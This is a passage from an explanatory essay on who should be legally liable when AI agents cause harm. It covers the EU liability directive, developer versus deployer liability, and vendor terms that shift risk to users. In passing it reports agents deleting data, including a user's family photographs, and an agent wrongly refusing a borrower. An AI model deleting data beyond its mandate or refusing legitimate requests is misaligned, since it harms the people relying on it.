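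The directive won't help the lender's borrower, though. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not discrimination alone or a purely financial loss such as a late fee. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS either, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

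The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. The borrower is left with her contract, national law on negligence and discrimination, and the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for harm from unlawful use of their data. Most of those claims would be against the lender, not the model's developer.

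### Developers or deployers?

The main argument for holding developers liable is that they can often prevent a failure most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this a general principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose 200 lenders use a model that misreads a common type of loan clause. Finding the fault and working around it might cost each lender $10,000, or $2 million in total, while the developer could correct it once for $500,000. Liability would give the developer a reason to do so. Developers also see failures across many customers, and they are often better able to pay compensation than a small deployer.

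But many failures come from choices that only the deployer makes. If the lender's policy doesn't address deferrals recorded by mistake, the developer can't supply the missing rule through training. The lender also decides what the agent may do, which cases go to staff and how much time officers have to review them. If the developer paid for every wrong refusal, the lender would have less reason to make these choices well. A developer that had to pay for mistakes it couldn't prevent might also raise its prices or refuse to serve lenders.

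A borrower shouldn't have to work out whose fault it was before she gets a refund. She has a contract with the lender and may not know which company built the model. The lender should compensate her in full, then recover some or all of the money from the developer if its product was at fault. The reruns would be useful evidence for dividing the cost. The developer should bear most of it if the agent repeatedly breaks a clear instruction in conditions the developer said it could handle, and the lender should if the instruction was unclear.

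Standard contracts often make it harder to hold the vendor responsible. Cursor's terms of September 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Suggestion Accuracy*, make the user responsible for "bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, counts similar clauses on 211 of the 343 platforms it follows. It isn't clear that a clause about suggestions covers an agent that runs a command itself, and courts won't always enforce such terms. But a small company is unlikely to negotiate different ones, and a lawsuit could cost more than the company lost from the failure.

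Before a large lender deploys the agent, it can negotiate for the developer to preserve old model versions, help with investigations and share the cost of faults that reasonable testing wouldn't have found. To protect companies the size of PocketOS, legislators could stop developers from excluding liability for such faults. Deployers would still pay for losses caused by excessive permissions, unclear policies and rushed reviews that they could have fixed themselves.
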